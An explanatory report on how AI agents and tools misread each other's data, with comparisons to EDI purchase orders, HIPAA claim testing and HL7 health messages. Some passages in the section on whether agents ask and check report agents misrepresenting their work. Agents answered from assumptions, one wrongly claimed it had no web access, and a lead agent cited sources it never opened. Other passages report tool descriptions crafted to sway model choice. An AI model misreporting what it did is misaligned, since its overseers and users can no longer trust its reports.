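| --- | --- | --- |
| In the message | Money: tax included or not | The lines and the total add up in only one way |
| In the message | Time: zone | The required offset is missing |
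| In the message | Effects: preview or commit | The schema rejects an option that the tool does not have |
| In a reference list | Money: minor units | The protocol's published rule gives the scale |
| In a reference list | Identity | A register gives the location or address behind each code |
| In a reference list | Status words | The specification defines the word for that kind of object |
| By asking | Time: end date | The other agent states the number of days or nights |
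| By asking | Absence | The sender explains whether the value is zero, unknown or irrelevant |
| By asking | Authority | Each side states whether it is committed, and until when |
| Only in the outcome | Effects: replace or add, reversible or not, if undocumented | The agent inspects the result, preferably in a test account |
| Only in the outcome | Evidence, if no independent record exists | The traveller walks to the station |
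| Only in the outcome | Change over time, if unannounced | A test request with a known answer gives a new one |

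## How well language models supply the missing meaning

MCP and A2A mostly rely on a language model to prevent mismatches like these. The model reads names, descriptions and examples, and infers what the developer meant. If a hotel tool has a field called `checkout_date`, for example, a model will probably infer without a formal definition that the guest leaves on that date and does not pay for that night, because hotels nearly always use the term that way.

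### The bet on the model

Petrova and colleagues describe this design as a trade-off. MCP and A2A have low formal expressiveness, so a program cannot reason logically over their descriptions. But they run on ordinary web technology, and a developer can add a tool by writing a few sentences about it instead of building a formal model.

Connecting 10 models to 100 tools with custom code takes 1,000 integrations. A shared protocol reduces that to about 110, one for each model and each tool. The lower effort seems to have helped adoption, since MCP's registry listed over 3,000 servers by early 2026. Developers evidently find the protocol easy to use, but the number of servers doesn't measure whether models understand the tools.

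The saving also shrinks if each model needs its own wording. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of servers, notes that a server presents the same descriptions to every model, although models respond differently to them. OpenAI at the time advised including examples but warned that they might make reasoning models perform worse.

Petrova and colleagues also make the main objection to the bet. When a model interprets a description, they write, "there is no proof its interpretation matches the tool author's intent". Anyone can check how a program derived a conclusion from an ontology, but a model may reach the same conclusion without leaving a proof that another program could check. They think this loss comes with any design that moves meaning into a model. They also note that some developers are putting structure back, as in Microsoft's NLWeb, which combines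 MCP with a public web vocabulary.

How well the bet pays off therefore depends on whether developers write accurate and complete descriptions, and on whether models read them correctly.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with the underlying code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. The researchers' software collected the code each tool runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether it matched the description. The model flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 775 servers (35%) had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description at all. The Python kit can take the description from a comment in the code, so a developer who doesn't know this may publish a tool without a description.

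One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. The developer of a trading tool promised that it would ask for the user's approval before submitting an order, but the code submitted the order directly. A PDF converter was described as working locally, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. The most common mismatch, at 35% of the total, was a description that listed functions the code did not have.

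Shi and colleagues checked 400 of the model's verdicts by hand. They found no mismatch in 8 of the 200 flagged tools they checked, and a mismatch in 5 of the 200 unflagged ones. The model left about 15,000 tools unflagged, so at that rate it may have missed nearly 400 mismatches. Correcting for both kinds of error gives about 2,200 tools with a mismatch, or 13% of those that had a description. This is a rough estimate because it depends on only five missed cases.

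An agent's exposure could be much lower or higher than this average. About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so an agent that uses a few carefully maintained servers might never encounter one. The count also includes milder problems, such as a tool that leaves undisclosed intermediate files on the disk.

### Descriptions that leave things out

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. ("Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality.) Three small language models from different developers scored each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and an average below 3 on any quality counted as a defect. Only 2.9% of the descriptions had no defect.

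| Defect | Share of tools |
| --- | --- |
| Limitations not stated | 89.8% |
| No guidance on when to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Parameters not explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples missing or poor | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |

The full description of PayPal's `create_invoice` tool, for instance, is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Hasan and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between servers from official organisations, such as PayPal and GitHub, and those from the community.

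The standard is strict enough that a tool can fail it without confusing anyone. `airbnb_search` counts as having an unclear purpose because the three models scored it 3, 2 and 3, yet most models could probably guess from the name what it does. Unstated limitations seem more serious, because a model often can't guess them. A stock-price tool in the study returned nothing if the start and end dates were the same. A model that asked for one day's price could easily conclude that there was no trading that day.

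### What better descriptions gained and cost

To find out how much these defects matter, Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions of tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. They also ran the tools themselves to collect real examples and limitations. Agents then attempted the tasks with the new descriptions:

| Model | Success before | Success after | Steps per task before | Steps per task after |
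| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. The results varied widely by subject. Qwen3-Coder's success rate in finance rose from 40% to 72.5%, while GLM-4.5's success rate in web search fell from 27% to 18%. Success rates fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject.

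The comparison is most reliable for Qwen3-Next, because Hasan and colleagues ran it with both sets of descriptions. For the other three models, they took the "before" figures from the original benchmark results, which used a different web search server. Qwen3-Next also received a shorter version of the new descriptions, without parameter explanations or examples, and was the only model that needed fewer steps. Perhaps the longer descriptions led the other models to explore more, but the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the model.

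After the rewrite, the typical description scored close to 5 on every quality, yet all four models still failed at least 70% of the tasks. Incomplete descriptions therefore explain only part of the failures. The other failures include misreadings and tasks that were too hard for these models, which all date from 2025. Newer models would probably solve more of the tasks with either set of descriptions. They could gain less from better wording, because they are better at inferring what a description omits, or more, because they make better use of the details.

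A good description also makes a model more likely to choose a tool. In an experiment in *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), models chose among servers with equivalent functions. They picked the server whose description followed the recommended standard 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

This helps as long as the developers of good tools also write the best descriptions. But Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that some edits to a tool's description alone drastically increased how often models used it. A developer who exaggerates may therefore attract more calls than one who describes the same tool honestly, and exaggeration was the most common mismatch Shi and colleagues found.

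### Similar names, long lists and unmarked errors

A model can also be confused by the combination of tools it has, even if each description is adequate. In its survey of 1,470 MCP servers, Microsoft found 775 tools whose names collided with another tool's. The most common name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers. If a client adds a prefix to keep such tools apart, a call will reach the tool the model picked, but the model still has to choose between, say, `web_search`, `google_search` and `search_web`.

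Long lists of tools make it harder for a model to choose the right one. Most servers in the survey had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. OpenAI suggested at the time that a model be offered fewer than 20 at once. Microsoft cites research in which large sets of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85%, and expects newer models to handle large sets better.

Tools that work on the same thing can also show agents different versions of it. Microsoft gives the example of a team of agents that can reach GitHub through a browser, a command line and an MCP server. If one agent switches to another branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and the next agent may edit the wrong version. Neither tool's description would normally mention the other.

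The survey also contains evidence for relying on models. Microsoft's software called the tools and collected 5,983 results that the servers had not marked as errors. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them (59%) reported an error in their text. The rate in normal use may be lower, because many servers require a login that the survey did not have. An application that trusted the error flag would have treated all these results as successes, while a model that read the text could notice the problem. The model could not always fix the problem, since one search tool's entire message was "error: job".

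### Whether models ask and check

In Fleming and colleagues' flight test, a script answered the models' questions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic study of more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service and contract negotiation. Each agent had its own files, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.6.

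Whether an agent asked for missing information depended largely on how the task was worded. The lead agent usually requested documents if the prompt stated which ones another agent held. When the prompt did not mention that information was missing, the lead agent often contacted none of the other agents, even though it could list them. One agent working on an antitrust case reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and had not been asked for it.

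Agents also sent one another confused requests, for example to analyse a document that only the sender had. Some recipients pointed out the mistake ("Those are probably on your machine"). Others answered from assumptions without mentioning that they had never seen the document.

Agents rarely checked what they were told. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although some agents reran calculations. Checks happened when the scenario's rules required them, for example through an automatic comparison of two results. Some agents negotiating contracts did read the terms back to each other before filing them, and their copies matched. So recent models can confirm a shared understanding, but they don't do it reliably without being told.

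The study identifies kinds of failure but doesn't estimate how common they are. Software did much of the labelling, and people checked the results that mattered most. Each model ran in its own agent software, so a recurring behaviour may come from that software rather than the model.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Opus 5 worked on an artificial assignment task containing a planted false code. The model adopted the code in 14 of 24 runs when it arrived as a tool result, but in none of the 22 runs that could be scored when it appeared as a plain statement in an earlier assistant message. This suggests that a server's mistake can go straight into the answer because the model trusts tools. That trust is usually sensible, since a booking system, for example, has booking records that the model lacks.

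None of these studies measures how well models match fields between two schemas, for example whether they notice that one company's `total` includes the tax that another company lists separately. This is a large gap in the evidence, because agents from different companies constantly have to match fields.

### How much is misalignment between agents?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely cited breakdown of failures in teams of agents. It sorts failures found in records of seven systems at work into 14 types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, gives one version of the totals, in which about 42% of failures came from faults in the specification or design of the system, 37% from misalignment between agents, and the rest from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time.

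The 37% is a share of failures, not of messages, and it includes more than misunderstandings. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built on the same data, defines the category as failing to track, interpret or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. Under this definition, an agent that understands another agent's message but ignores it counts as misaligned, even though there is no semantic mismatch.

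*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the three most common types of mistake were repeating a step (15.7%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) and not noticing when to stop (12.4%). An agent working alone could make all three.

The figures are also old, since the models listed in Cemri and colleagues' conference abstract (GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama) are several generations behind current ones. Repeated steps may well be rarer now. The problems that Shekkizhar and colleagues found in 2026, such as not asking for a missing document, have more to do with what each agent knows about the others.

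Assigning a single cause to each failure is also a simplification. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes often interact. For example, a vague instruction may lead one agent to guess, and a second agent may then fail to question the guess. One annotator might label this a specification fault and another might label it misalignment.

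### What a better model can cure

When an agent misunderstands a tool, the description may have been wrong, it may have been incomplete, or the model may have misread a good one. Suppose a hotel tool returns a `price` of 180 before tax, and the agent tells the traveller that 180 is the final price:

| Cause | The description of `price` | What a better model could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | "Price including tax" | Notice only if other evidence contradicts it |
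| Incomplete | "Price of the room" | Guess the usual convention, or ask |
| Misread | "Price before tax" | Read it correctly |

The agent gives the same answer in each case, so a failure rate alone does not show the cause. To find it, a developer could first compare the description with the code, as Shi and colleagues did, and correct any errors. The developer could then add any missing information and run the task again, as Hasan and colleagues did. If the agent still reported 180 as the final price, it had probably misread the description. No study described here applies all these steps to the same failures, so the share of failures due to each cause is unknown.

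Better models should make misreadings rare. With incomplete descriptions, they soon reach a limit. Suppose that 100 hotel tools all describe the field as "Price of the room", and that 70 of them include tax and 30 do not. If a model assumes with probability r that tax is included, its expected share of correct answers is

0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r

This is highest when r = 1, so even the best possible reader of this text is right only 70% of the time. (The numbers are invented, but a similar limit exists whenever tools with the same description behave differently.) To do better, the model needs more information, which it could get by asking the server or looking for a separate tax line. A more capable model may be more likely to think of this, but the information has to be available.

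*Global Coherence* (2026) makes a related argument about teams of agents, distinguishing between what an agent can infer from its information and how capable its model is. In its studies, changing how the models reasoned did not remove the failures, but supplying the missing information did. Cemri and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025, writing that better base models would be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026).

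When a description is wrong, a better model has even less information from which to work out the correct meaning, since a careful reader will believe "Price including tax". The model might detect the error if the result is obviously wrong, as when a weather tool returns exchange rates, but 180 is a normal price for a room.

A model can detect far more if it sees the code, though the wording of the question matters. When Shi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether a description was consistent with the code, it caught 47% of the real mismatches in their hand-checked sample. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. Asking both questions and having the model settle any disagreement between the answers caught 97%, with 4% false alarms. A marketplace could run this check before listing a server. An agent that calls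 another company's server usually can't, because it doesn't have the code.

### Why agreement between two agents proves little

Developers sometimes try to catch misreadings by having a second agent interpret the same message. *The Six Sigma Agent* recommends redundancy and consensus to make agents reliable. A second agent is a good check only if its mistakes are independent of the first agent's.

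Suppose a field has two possible readings and each of two agents picks the right one with probability 0.9. If they choose independently, both are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time (0.81 / 0.82).

Now suppose that on a share c of messages the second agent is bound to read the field the same way as the first, and that on the rest it chooses independently. The probability that they agree and are right is 0.9c + 0.81(1 − c), and the probability that they agree and are wrong is 0.1c + 0.01(1 − c). This gives:

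| Share of messages with a common reading (c) | Chance that an agreed reading is right |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% |
| 0.9 | 90.7% |
| 1 | 90.0% |

At c = 1 the second agent adds nothing, because the first was already right 90% of the time.

Two agents built on the same model are likely to have a high c. They learned the same conventions from the same training data, so if the model tends to assume that prices include tax, both agents will assume it. They also usually read the same description, so an omission in it affects both. Using models from different companies doesn't fix omissions in the description. It should reduce shared assumptions, though these models learn from much of the same public text.

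Agreement is worth even less if one agent has seen the other's answer. In one case that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was disabled, although it could have fetched pages with a script. The other agents accepted this, and the team stopped trying. In another case, a lead agent filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", but it had read only another agent's quotations and had not opened any of the four sites.

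The wording of a question can matter as much as the number of agents answering it. When Shi and colleagues asked one model about 400 tools in two opposite ways, its answers differed for 153 of them, either on whether there was a mismatch or on what kind. Two agents that receive the same question may agree partly because of its phrasing. For the hotel price, it would be more useful for a second agent to look up the tax rules or compare the price with the final bill than to reread "Price of the room".

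## Electronic data interchange and trading partner agreements

Companies dealt with ambiguous prices long before language models existed. Since the 1970s they have sent one another orders and invoices through electronic data interchange (EDI), in which a program at one company writes a coded message and a program at another loads it without retyping. These programs could not infer what a field meant, so people had to agree on its meaning beforehand.

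EDI began in freight. *Interoperability in Information and Information Systems in the Furtherance of Trade* (Palfrey and Gasser, 2012) traces it to a US committee, formed in 1968, that included railways, shipping lines and other carriers. The carriers wanted a standard that worked on any make of computer, that companies could customise, and that covered the format of documents but not their content. The committee released its standards in 1975. By the 1980s Ford and Chrysler were using EDI with their suppliers, and grocery, retail and pharmaceutical companies soon followed.

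The two main standards today are X12, used mostly in North America, and EDIFACT, common in Europe. The American National Standards Institute chartered the X12 committee in 1979. Clark Atlanta University's *ANSI X12* describes the committee's job as defining the structure, format and content of business transactions, so it went further than the carriers had. ISO/TC 154's *ISO 9735 EDIFACT Application level syntax rules* says the syntax of EDIFACT, a United Nations standard, was approved as an international standard in 1987, and names retail, shipping and customs as heavy users.

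X12 gives each kind of document a number. A purchase order is an 850, the seller's answer to it is an 855, and an invoice is an 810.

### One line of an order

Suppose a shop orders ten cases of a product at 2.00 per unit. In X12, the order line could look like this:

```
PO1*1*10*CA*2.00*PE*VP*K-204~
```

Asterisks separate the fields, and a field's position determines its meaning:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
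| --- | --- | --- |
| PO101 | 1 | Line number |
| PO102 | 10 | Quantity ordered |
| PO103 | CA | Unit of the quantity: case |
| PO104 | 2.00 | Unit price |
| PO105 | PE | Basis of the price: per each |
| PO106 | VP | The next field holds the seller's part number |
| PO107 | K-204 | The part number |

The line does not contain the number of units in a case, so the seller has to get it from another part of the order or from a catalogue. If a case holds 24 units, the order is worth 10 × 24 × 2.00 = 480. A seller whose software ignores PO105 multiplies 10 by 2.00 and gets 20 from the same valid line. If the seller's catalogue lists 12 units per case, even a program that handles PO105 correctly gets 240.

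A program might well ignore PO105. The Defense Logistics Agency's *850 Purchase Order*, a guide for suppliers to the US government, includes the field, but an agency guide for an older version of X12 omits it and has suppliers read PO104 as the price per vendor unit. Software written for the older guide would value the shop's order at 20.

The codes are also easy to confuse. CA means "Case" in the US Treasury's *Unit of Issue*, a list of unit codes, but "Catalog" in Stedi's *639 Basis of Unit Price Code*, which lists the values for PO105. The PO105 list includes both units, such as "per dozen", and kinds of price, such as "estimated". PO105 holds only one code, so a buyer who uses it to mark a price as estimated cannot also use it to show that the price is per each.

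An EDIFACT message can include the basis of a price more fully, as a number and a unit, so a price can apply to 200 kilos. GS1 (2016), the organisation behind product barcodes, calls for these fields in its retail version of EDIFACT when companies order and invoice a product in different units. Its example is sugar, which shops order in packs and suppliers invoice in kilos.

A total amount would expose the mismatch in the shop's order. X12 has an optional "hash total", but it adds up only the quantities, so it is 10 under both readings. The newer Defense Logistics Agency guide also allows the sender to include the total amount it calculated. If the shop adds `AMT*TT*480~`, a seller that calculates 20 can see that something is wrong, provided its software compares the two amounts.

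Walmart's *850 Purchase Order* requires a total for this kind of check, but puts it in a field called "Unit Price", with a quantity that is always 1. In the sample order the total is 41.28, the sum of what the customer pays for the item (33.63), shipping (5.97) and tax (1.68). The price on the order line is 23.50, presumably what Walmart pays the supplier. It isn't part of the sum, so a supplier that misread it couldn't detect the error by checking the total. For gift orders the total is zero.

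### What each acknowledgement proves

After sending the order, the shop may receive several acknowledgements. It requests the first, the TA1, with a code in the file's envelope, which names the sender and receiver. The TA1 confirms that the file arrived and that the seller's system could read the envelope, but it confirms nothing about the order inside.

The seller's translation software next sends a functional acknowledgement, the 997, after checking the order's syntax, for example whether required fields are present. Health insurers use a newer version, the 999, which can also report violations of an implementation guide. EDIFACT's counterpart is the CONTRL message. The shop's line passes the syntax check under either reading of the price. A 997 also doesn't prove that the order has reached the seller's sales system.

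The 855 is the first message in which the seller responds to the terms of the order. It can accept the order, reject it or propose changes. An acceptance shows only that the seller agreed to the order as its people or software understood it. SY by Cegedim's *What is ASC X12* shows an 855 for aircraft parts that has a code for "accepted" and no order lines. Under the newer Defense Logistics Agency guide, a buyer can require an 855 that repeats the data in the order. This lets the buyer detect a changed quantity but not a misread price basis, because a seller that copies back 10, CA, 2.00 and PE could still take the total to be 20.

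| Message | What it shows | What a seller could still believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TA1 | The file arrived with a readable envelope | Anything, since it may not have read the order |
| 997 or 999 | The order's syntax is acceptable | The order is worth 20 |
| 855 without a total | The seller accepts the order | The order is worth 20 |
| 855 with the seller's own total | The seller accepts the order at that total | Nothing that changes the total |

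If no acknowledgement contains a total, the shop may discover the mismatch only when the invoice arrives.

### How partners settled the meaning

Since the standards left so much open, companies wrote implementation guides, which specify how to use a standard document in their own trade. The newer Defense Logistics Agency guide has about 240 pages on purchase orders alone. Much of this detail concerns meaning. For example, the agency's orders are in US dollars unless they specify another currency, so anyone who has read the guide knows how to interpret an order with no currency listed.

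Some codes would be hard to interpret without a guide. In the agency's older guide, the freight code PP stands for "Prepaid (by Seller)" and PS for "Paid by Seller". With PP, the seller adds freight to the invoice as a separate charge. With PS, the unit price already includes it. The X12 code ZZ means "Mutually Defined". The agency uses it in the reference numbers for a whole order to introduce the required delivery date. Walmart uses it for marketing and returns messages. Its guide marks these messages as "Must use" in one place and includes an instruction to suppliers not to use them in another.

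A trading partner agreement settles what the guide leaves to the two companies. CData's *SNIP Validation for EDI Documents* explains that they have to agree at least on the standard, its version and the types of document they will exchange. They also have to choose identifiers. Stedi's *What makes EDI so hard?* counts 544 possible kinds of product identifier for PO106, and a seller that knows its products only by part number can't fill an order that uses the buyer's own codes.

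The partners then exchange test documents. The shop could send the order for ten cases and ask for a test invoice, which should come to 480. This checks the software at both companies as well as the catalogue's case size. The Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software never had this kind of end-to-end test. The envelope has a field to separate test data from real orders, but how it is used can depend on a local rule. For example, the older Defense Logistics Agency guide tells users of one translation program to mark their tests as production data.

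People catch some of what the tests miss. In the food and supply system described in the Defense Logistics Agency's *STORES and EDI Requirements* (2017), vendors should submit catalogue changes by noon on Friday so that the agency can review item changes before it updates the catalogues. Reviewers could notice a new case size then. After delivery, the system compares the customer's receipt with the vendor's invoice and pays the lines that match. Someone has to research any discrepancy before the agency pays.

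Stedi, which sells EDI software, argues in a post that people have to match the fields between two companies' systems because mistakes are too costly. If a program confused "Shipper Address" with "Shipping Address", for instance, orders would go to the shipper's own warehouse. The post's dismissal of AI as something that doesn't work is outdated, but its objection to unchecked guesses is still reasonable.

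### The cost of agreeing in pairs

If n companies all trade with one another and every pair needs its own agreement, they need n(n − 1)/2 agreements. For 100 companies that is 4,950, and for 1,000 it is 499,500.

Most companies trade with only a few others, so a more realistic case might be 20 retailers that all buy from the same 500 suppliers, for a total of 10,000 trading relationships. If each retailer writes one guide for all its suppliers, the retailers write only 20 guides, but each supplier still has to implement all 20, so the suppliers' work hardly shrinks. If the retailers agree on one common guide, each of the 520 companies implements it only once.

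MCP brings a similar saving on connections, but not on agreements about prices or case sizes.

Trading partners also need to keep their agreements up to date. A revision of ecUtopia's guidelines for retailers made several invoice fields mandatory, so a supplier whose invoices had always passed could start having them rejected with an error. A supplier that misses a change in what a field means gets no such warning.

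### Could one standard fix the meaning?

Damsgaard and Truex (2000), in *Binary trading relations and the limits of EDI standards*, argue that an EDI standard can supply a basic grammar for companies to adapt but can never become an "Esperanto of institutional communication". They regard EDI standards as a language that companies test and renegotiate with each exchange, unlike more stable technical standards. A term must therefore have one meaning at the level of the institution that publishes the standard and another between two particular partners.

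Stedi makes a similar argument from practice. Walmart attaches a gift message to a whole order, whereas Amazon attaches one to each line item, so a brand that sells through both has to handle two versions of the same X12 document. Both retailers use the standard correctly, but they sell gifts differently, and a standard that allowed only one arrangement would lose one of them as a user.

The main objection to Damsgaard and Truex is that large buyers fixed meanings across thousands of relations. A supplier that wants Walmart's orders has to read them as Walmart's guide prescribes, even if the guide uses "Unit Price" in an odd way. The Berkman Center's *Interoperability Case Study* lists the three big US carmakers among the first large users of EDI combined with just-in-time delivery, followed closely by Walmart and Sears. Industry guides also fixed meanings, without a single dominant buyer.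 GS1's retail guide defines the price used for calculation in an order as always net, after charges and allowances, and X12 publishes its own implementation guides to make X12 documents more consistent.

This objection shows that not every pair must negotiate from scratch. It is weaker against the claim about a single standard, because the meaning came from Walmart's guide or GS1's, and a supplier with customers in two industries may still need more than one guide. A dominant buyer also saves work partly by shifting it to suppliers. An agent that finds a new server lacks the buyer's power, and it has no industry guide to rely on unless someone writes one.

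### Seven types of check for insurance claims

The US health insurance industry, for example, added checks to messages it was already exchanging. HIPAA, a 1996 law, led to compulsory standard formats, based largely on X12, for insurers, the clearinghouses that pass on claims, and doctors and hospitals that bill electronically. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Testing! Testing! Do You Read Me?*, state agencies had previously been able to manage testing with the providers that agreed to send electronic transactions, but HIPAA made the task far larger.

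The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), an industry group, divided the testing into seven types, which TIBCO's *HIPAA Types of Testing* reproduces from WEDI's white paper. The errors in this table are illustrations:

| Type | What it checks | An error it would catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | X12 syntax | Letters in a numeric field |
| 2 | Rules of the HIPAA implementation guide | A code that the guide does not allow |
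| 3 | Balancing of amounts | Lines of 100 and 80 with a total of 200 |
| 4 | Relations between segments | An accident claim with no accident date |
| 5 | External code sets | A procedure code that is not on the published list |
| 6 | Rules for a particular kind of service | An ambulance claim with no details of the journey |
| 7 | Rules of a particular trading partner | A missing number that only one insurer requires |

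Types 3 to 6 go well beyond the usual checks on a tool call. A Type 3 check would have caught the misread purchase order if the order had included a total and the seller had compared it with its own calculation. JSON Schema has no keyword for adding up lines, so an MCP server's developer would have to write that check separately.

All seven types of check compare the claim with rules, lists or other parts of the claim. If a doctor's office bills a short visit under the code for a long one, the claim can pass them all. To find that error, someone has to check the patient's record or ask the patient.

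WEDI's types became a common way to organise tests, although Stedi's *What are claim edits and repairs?* notes that WEDI sets guidelines, not standards. *Testing and Certification*, from Hawaii's Medicaid programme, Med-QUEST, told providers to test their systems for all seven types. Under the Illinois Department of Healthcare and Family Services' *Edits, Rejections and Acknowledgements* (2011), a type 2 failure causes the entire transaction set containing the error to be rejected. Since one set can hold many claims, a single bad code could delay payment for other patients' treatment.

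Type 7 was the hardest to automate in general software because each insurer had its own rules. Oracle's *Implementing SNIP Validation in HIPAA* describes all seven types, but Oracle's healthcare product does not implement Type 7. Partners could still test those rules directly. The New Jersey Department of Banking and Insurance's *Transaction & Code Sets Testing Guide* (2003) describes plans for separate tests with trading partners and for round-trip tests that follow a transaction through its whole life cycle.

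### Shared vocabularies

Around 2000, another retrofit, a project called ebXML, tried to reduce the number of private definitions by developing core components, which are definitions of common business data that different industries and documents can reuse. An "amount", for example, is a number together with its currency. The Universal Business Language (UBL) turned the idea into ready-made orders and invoices in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. Interoperable Europe lists the core components specification among the standards UBL uses.

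In UBL, the shop could write its quantity and price like this:

```xml
<cbc:Quantity unitCode="XCS">10</cbc:Quantity>
<cac:Price>
  <cbc:PriceAmount currencyID="USD">2.00</cbc:PriceAmount>
  <cbc:BaseQuantity unitCode="EA">1</cbc:BaseQuantity>
</cac:Price>
```

The price now has a currency, which a validator can require, and a base quantity of one unit. A programmer is less likely to overlook the base quantity than two letters in the fifth field of a line. But the base quantity is optional, and software that ignores it still gets 20. The seller also still needs the case size.

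At first, no law required companies to use UBL, and the groups that might have promoted it had different priorities. Williams (2000), in *Institutionalisation of e-Business Standards*, argues that companies using standards commit to those of their own sector, while technology vendors put their resources into generic ones such as UBL. The Berkman Center's summary, from around 2012, reports that few companies had adopted XML-based EDI, that many of their implementations were not fully interoperable, and that support from major software companies had largely faded.

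Governments gave UBL a stronger start because their suppliers had an incentive to use it. Cover Pages' *Danish National XML Committee Announces UBL Adoption* (2004) reports that Denmark was the first country to adopt it, using an early version to connect state authorities' systems with a public procurement portal. A 2014 EU directive required public bodies to accept electronic invoices that follow a common European standard, and UBL is one of the two formats approved for that standard.

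Denmark also developed its own variety, OIOUBL. According to guidance from Peppol, a network for exchanging such documents across borders, Danish customers may ask foreign suppliers for OIOUBL, and Danish invoicing companies can usually convert between it and Peppol's format. In March 2026 the Danish Business Authority outlined a plan to replace OIOUBL with a format based on Peppol's but with Danish extensions, according to Thomson Reuters' *Regulatory updates*.

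## Health data standards from HL7 version 2 to FHIR

Hospitals have spent nearly four decades adding meaning to messages they were already exchanging. Many of their formats come from HL7, a standards body founded in 1987 that published two generations of messaging standards before FHIR.

### Version 2 and its local codes

In HL7 version 2, a laboratory could report a blood glucose result like this:

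```
OBX|1|NM|GLU^Glucose^L||5.5|mmol/L|||||F
```

The line contains the test, the value, the unit and a status, where `F` means final. The `L` marks `GLU` as the laboratory's own code. Another laboratory could call the same test `GLUC`, or use `GLU` for glucose in urine. Many fields are optional. A hospital that needs something the standard lacks can add its own lines, whose names begin with Z.

This freedom helped version 2 spread, because a hospital could connect two systems without changing how either stored its data. Australian hospitals first used it for patient administration on a single campus. According to Health Intersections' *HL7 Progress Report* (2012), its use grew over 20 years to cover diagnostic reports, first within hospitals and later between providers. But at each new connection, people had to work out what the other side's codes meant, and the names often didn't help much.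 Lin, Vreeman and colleagues, in *Correctness of Voluntary LOINC Mapping for Laboratory Tests in Three Large Institutions*, point out that "red blood cells" could mean cells in blood in one system and cells in spinal fluid in another.

The first retrofit added shared codes without changing the message format, so software that already read version 2 messages could still read messages that used the codes. Work on LOINC, the code system for laboratory tests, began in 1994. A laboratory could replace its local code, `GLU^Glucose^L`, with `15074-8^Glucose^LN`, and any receiver with the LOINC list could look up the test.

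### One model for every message

HL7's working groups each maintained their own parts of version 2 without checking them against the others. Version 3 was meant to fix this by deriving every message from a single model of health information, the Reference Information Model (RIM). *History of the HL7 RIM and HL7 version 3* (Spronk, 2022) dates the decision to develop the RIM to April 1996. By 1999 it had 130 classes and 987 attributes. Its developers then merged similar classes until fewer than two dozen remained, and used codes to express the differences. For example, a glucose test is an "Act" whether a doctor is ordering it or a laboratory has performed it, and a "mood" code shows which. The hotel agent that treated a request for an offer as an order had no such code to check.

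To create a message, designers narrowed the RIM to one field, such as laboratory medicine, and then narrowed that to a single message. Much of the model's structure ended up in the messages, which made them long.

Smith and Ceusters (2006) argued in *HL7 RIM* that the model was incoherent because it confused records with the things they describe. The RIM defined an Act as a record of something done or intended, but its examples included actions themselves, such as surgery. It gave a person and a dog as examples of a LivingSubject, but the only states it allowed for one were "normal" and "nullified", the latter meaning "created in error". "Stopping a medication" could mean that the patient stopped taking the drug, or that someone changed a record's state from active to aborted. Smith and Ceusters wanted HL7 to build two separate models, one of health care and one of information about it.

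In *Schadow Response*, Schadow, one of the RIM's developers, answered that readers should put "information about" before every class name. This makes sense of the odd LivingSubject, since someone can nullify information about a person. Mead Walker, who had led HL7's data modelling committee, questioned whether the confusion mattered in practice. In an email printed in HL7 Watch's *Is there a difference between a person and a door?* (2006), Walker wrote that one can usually learn whether a man has a moustache as easily from a photograph as from his face. Smith replied that a patient's raised blood pressure may last for hours, while a reading taken at 4.07 p.m. also depends on the patient's posture and the size of the cuff.

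Smith's example shows that the distinction is real, but it does not describe a message that went wrong. Neither side reported how often the confusion had caused errors in a program. Ceusters and Smith (2009) later complained that a rebuttal had explained how the inconsistencies arose in a large volunteer organisation but had not answered their specific claims.

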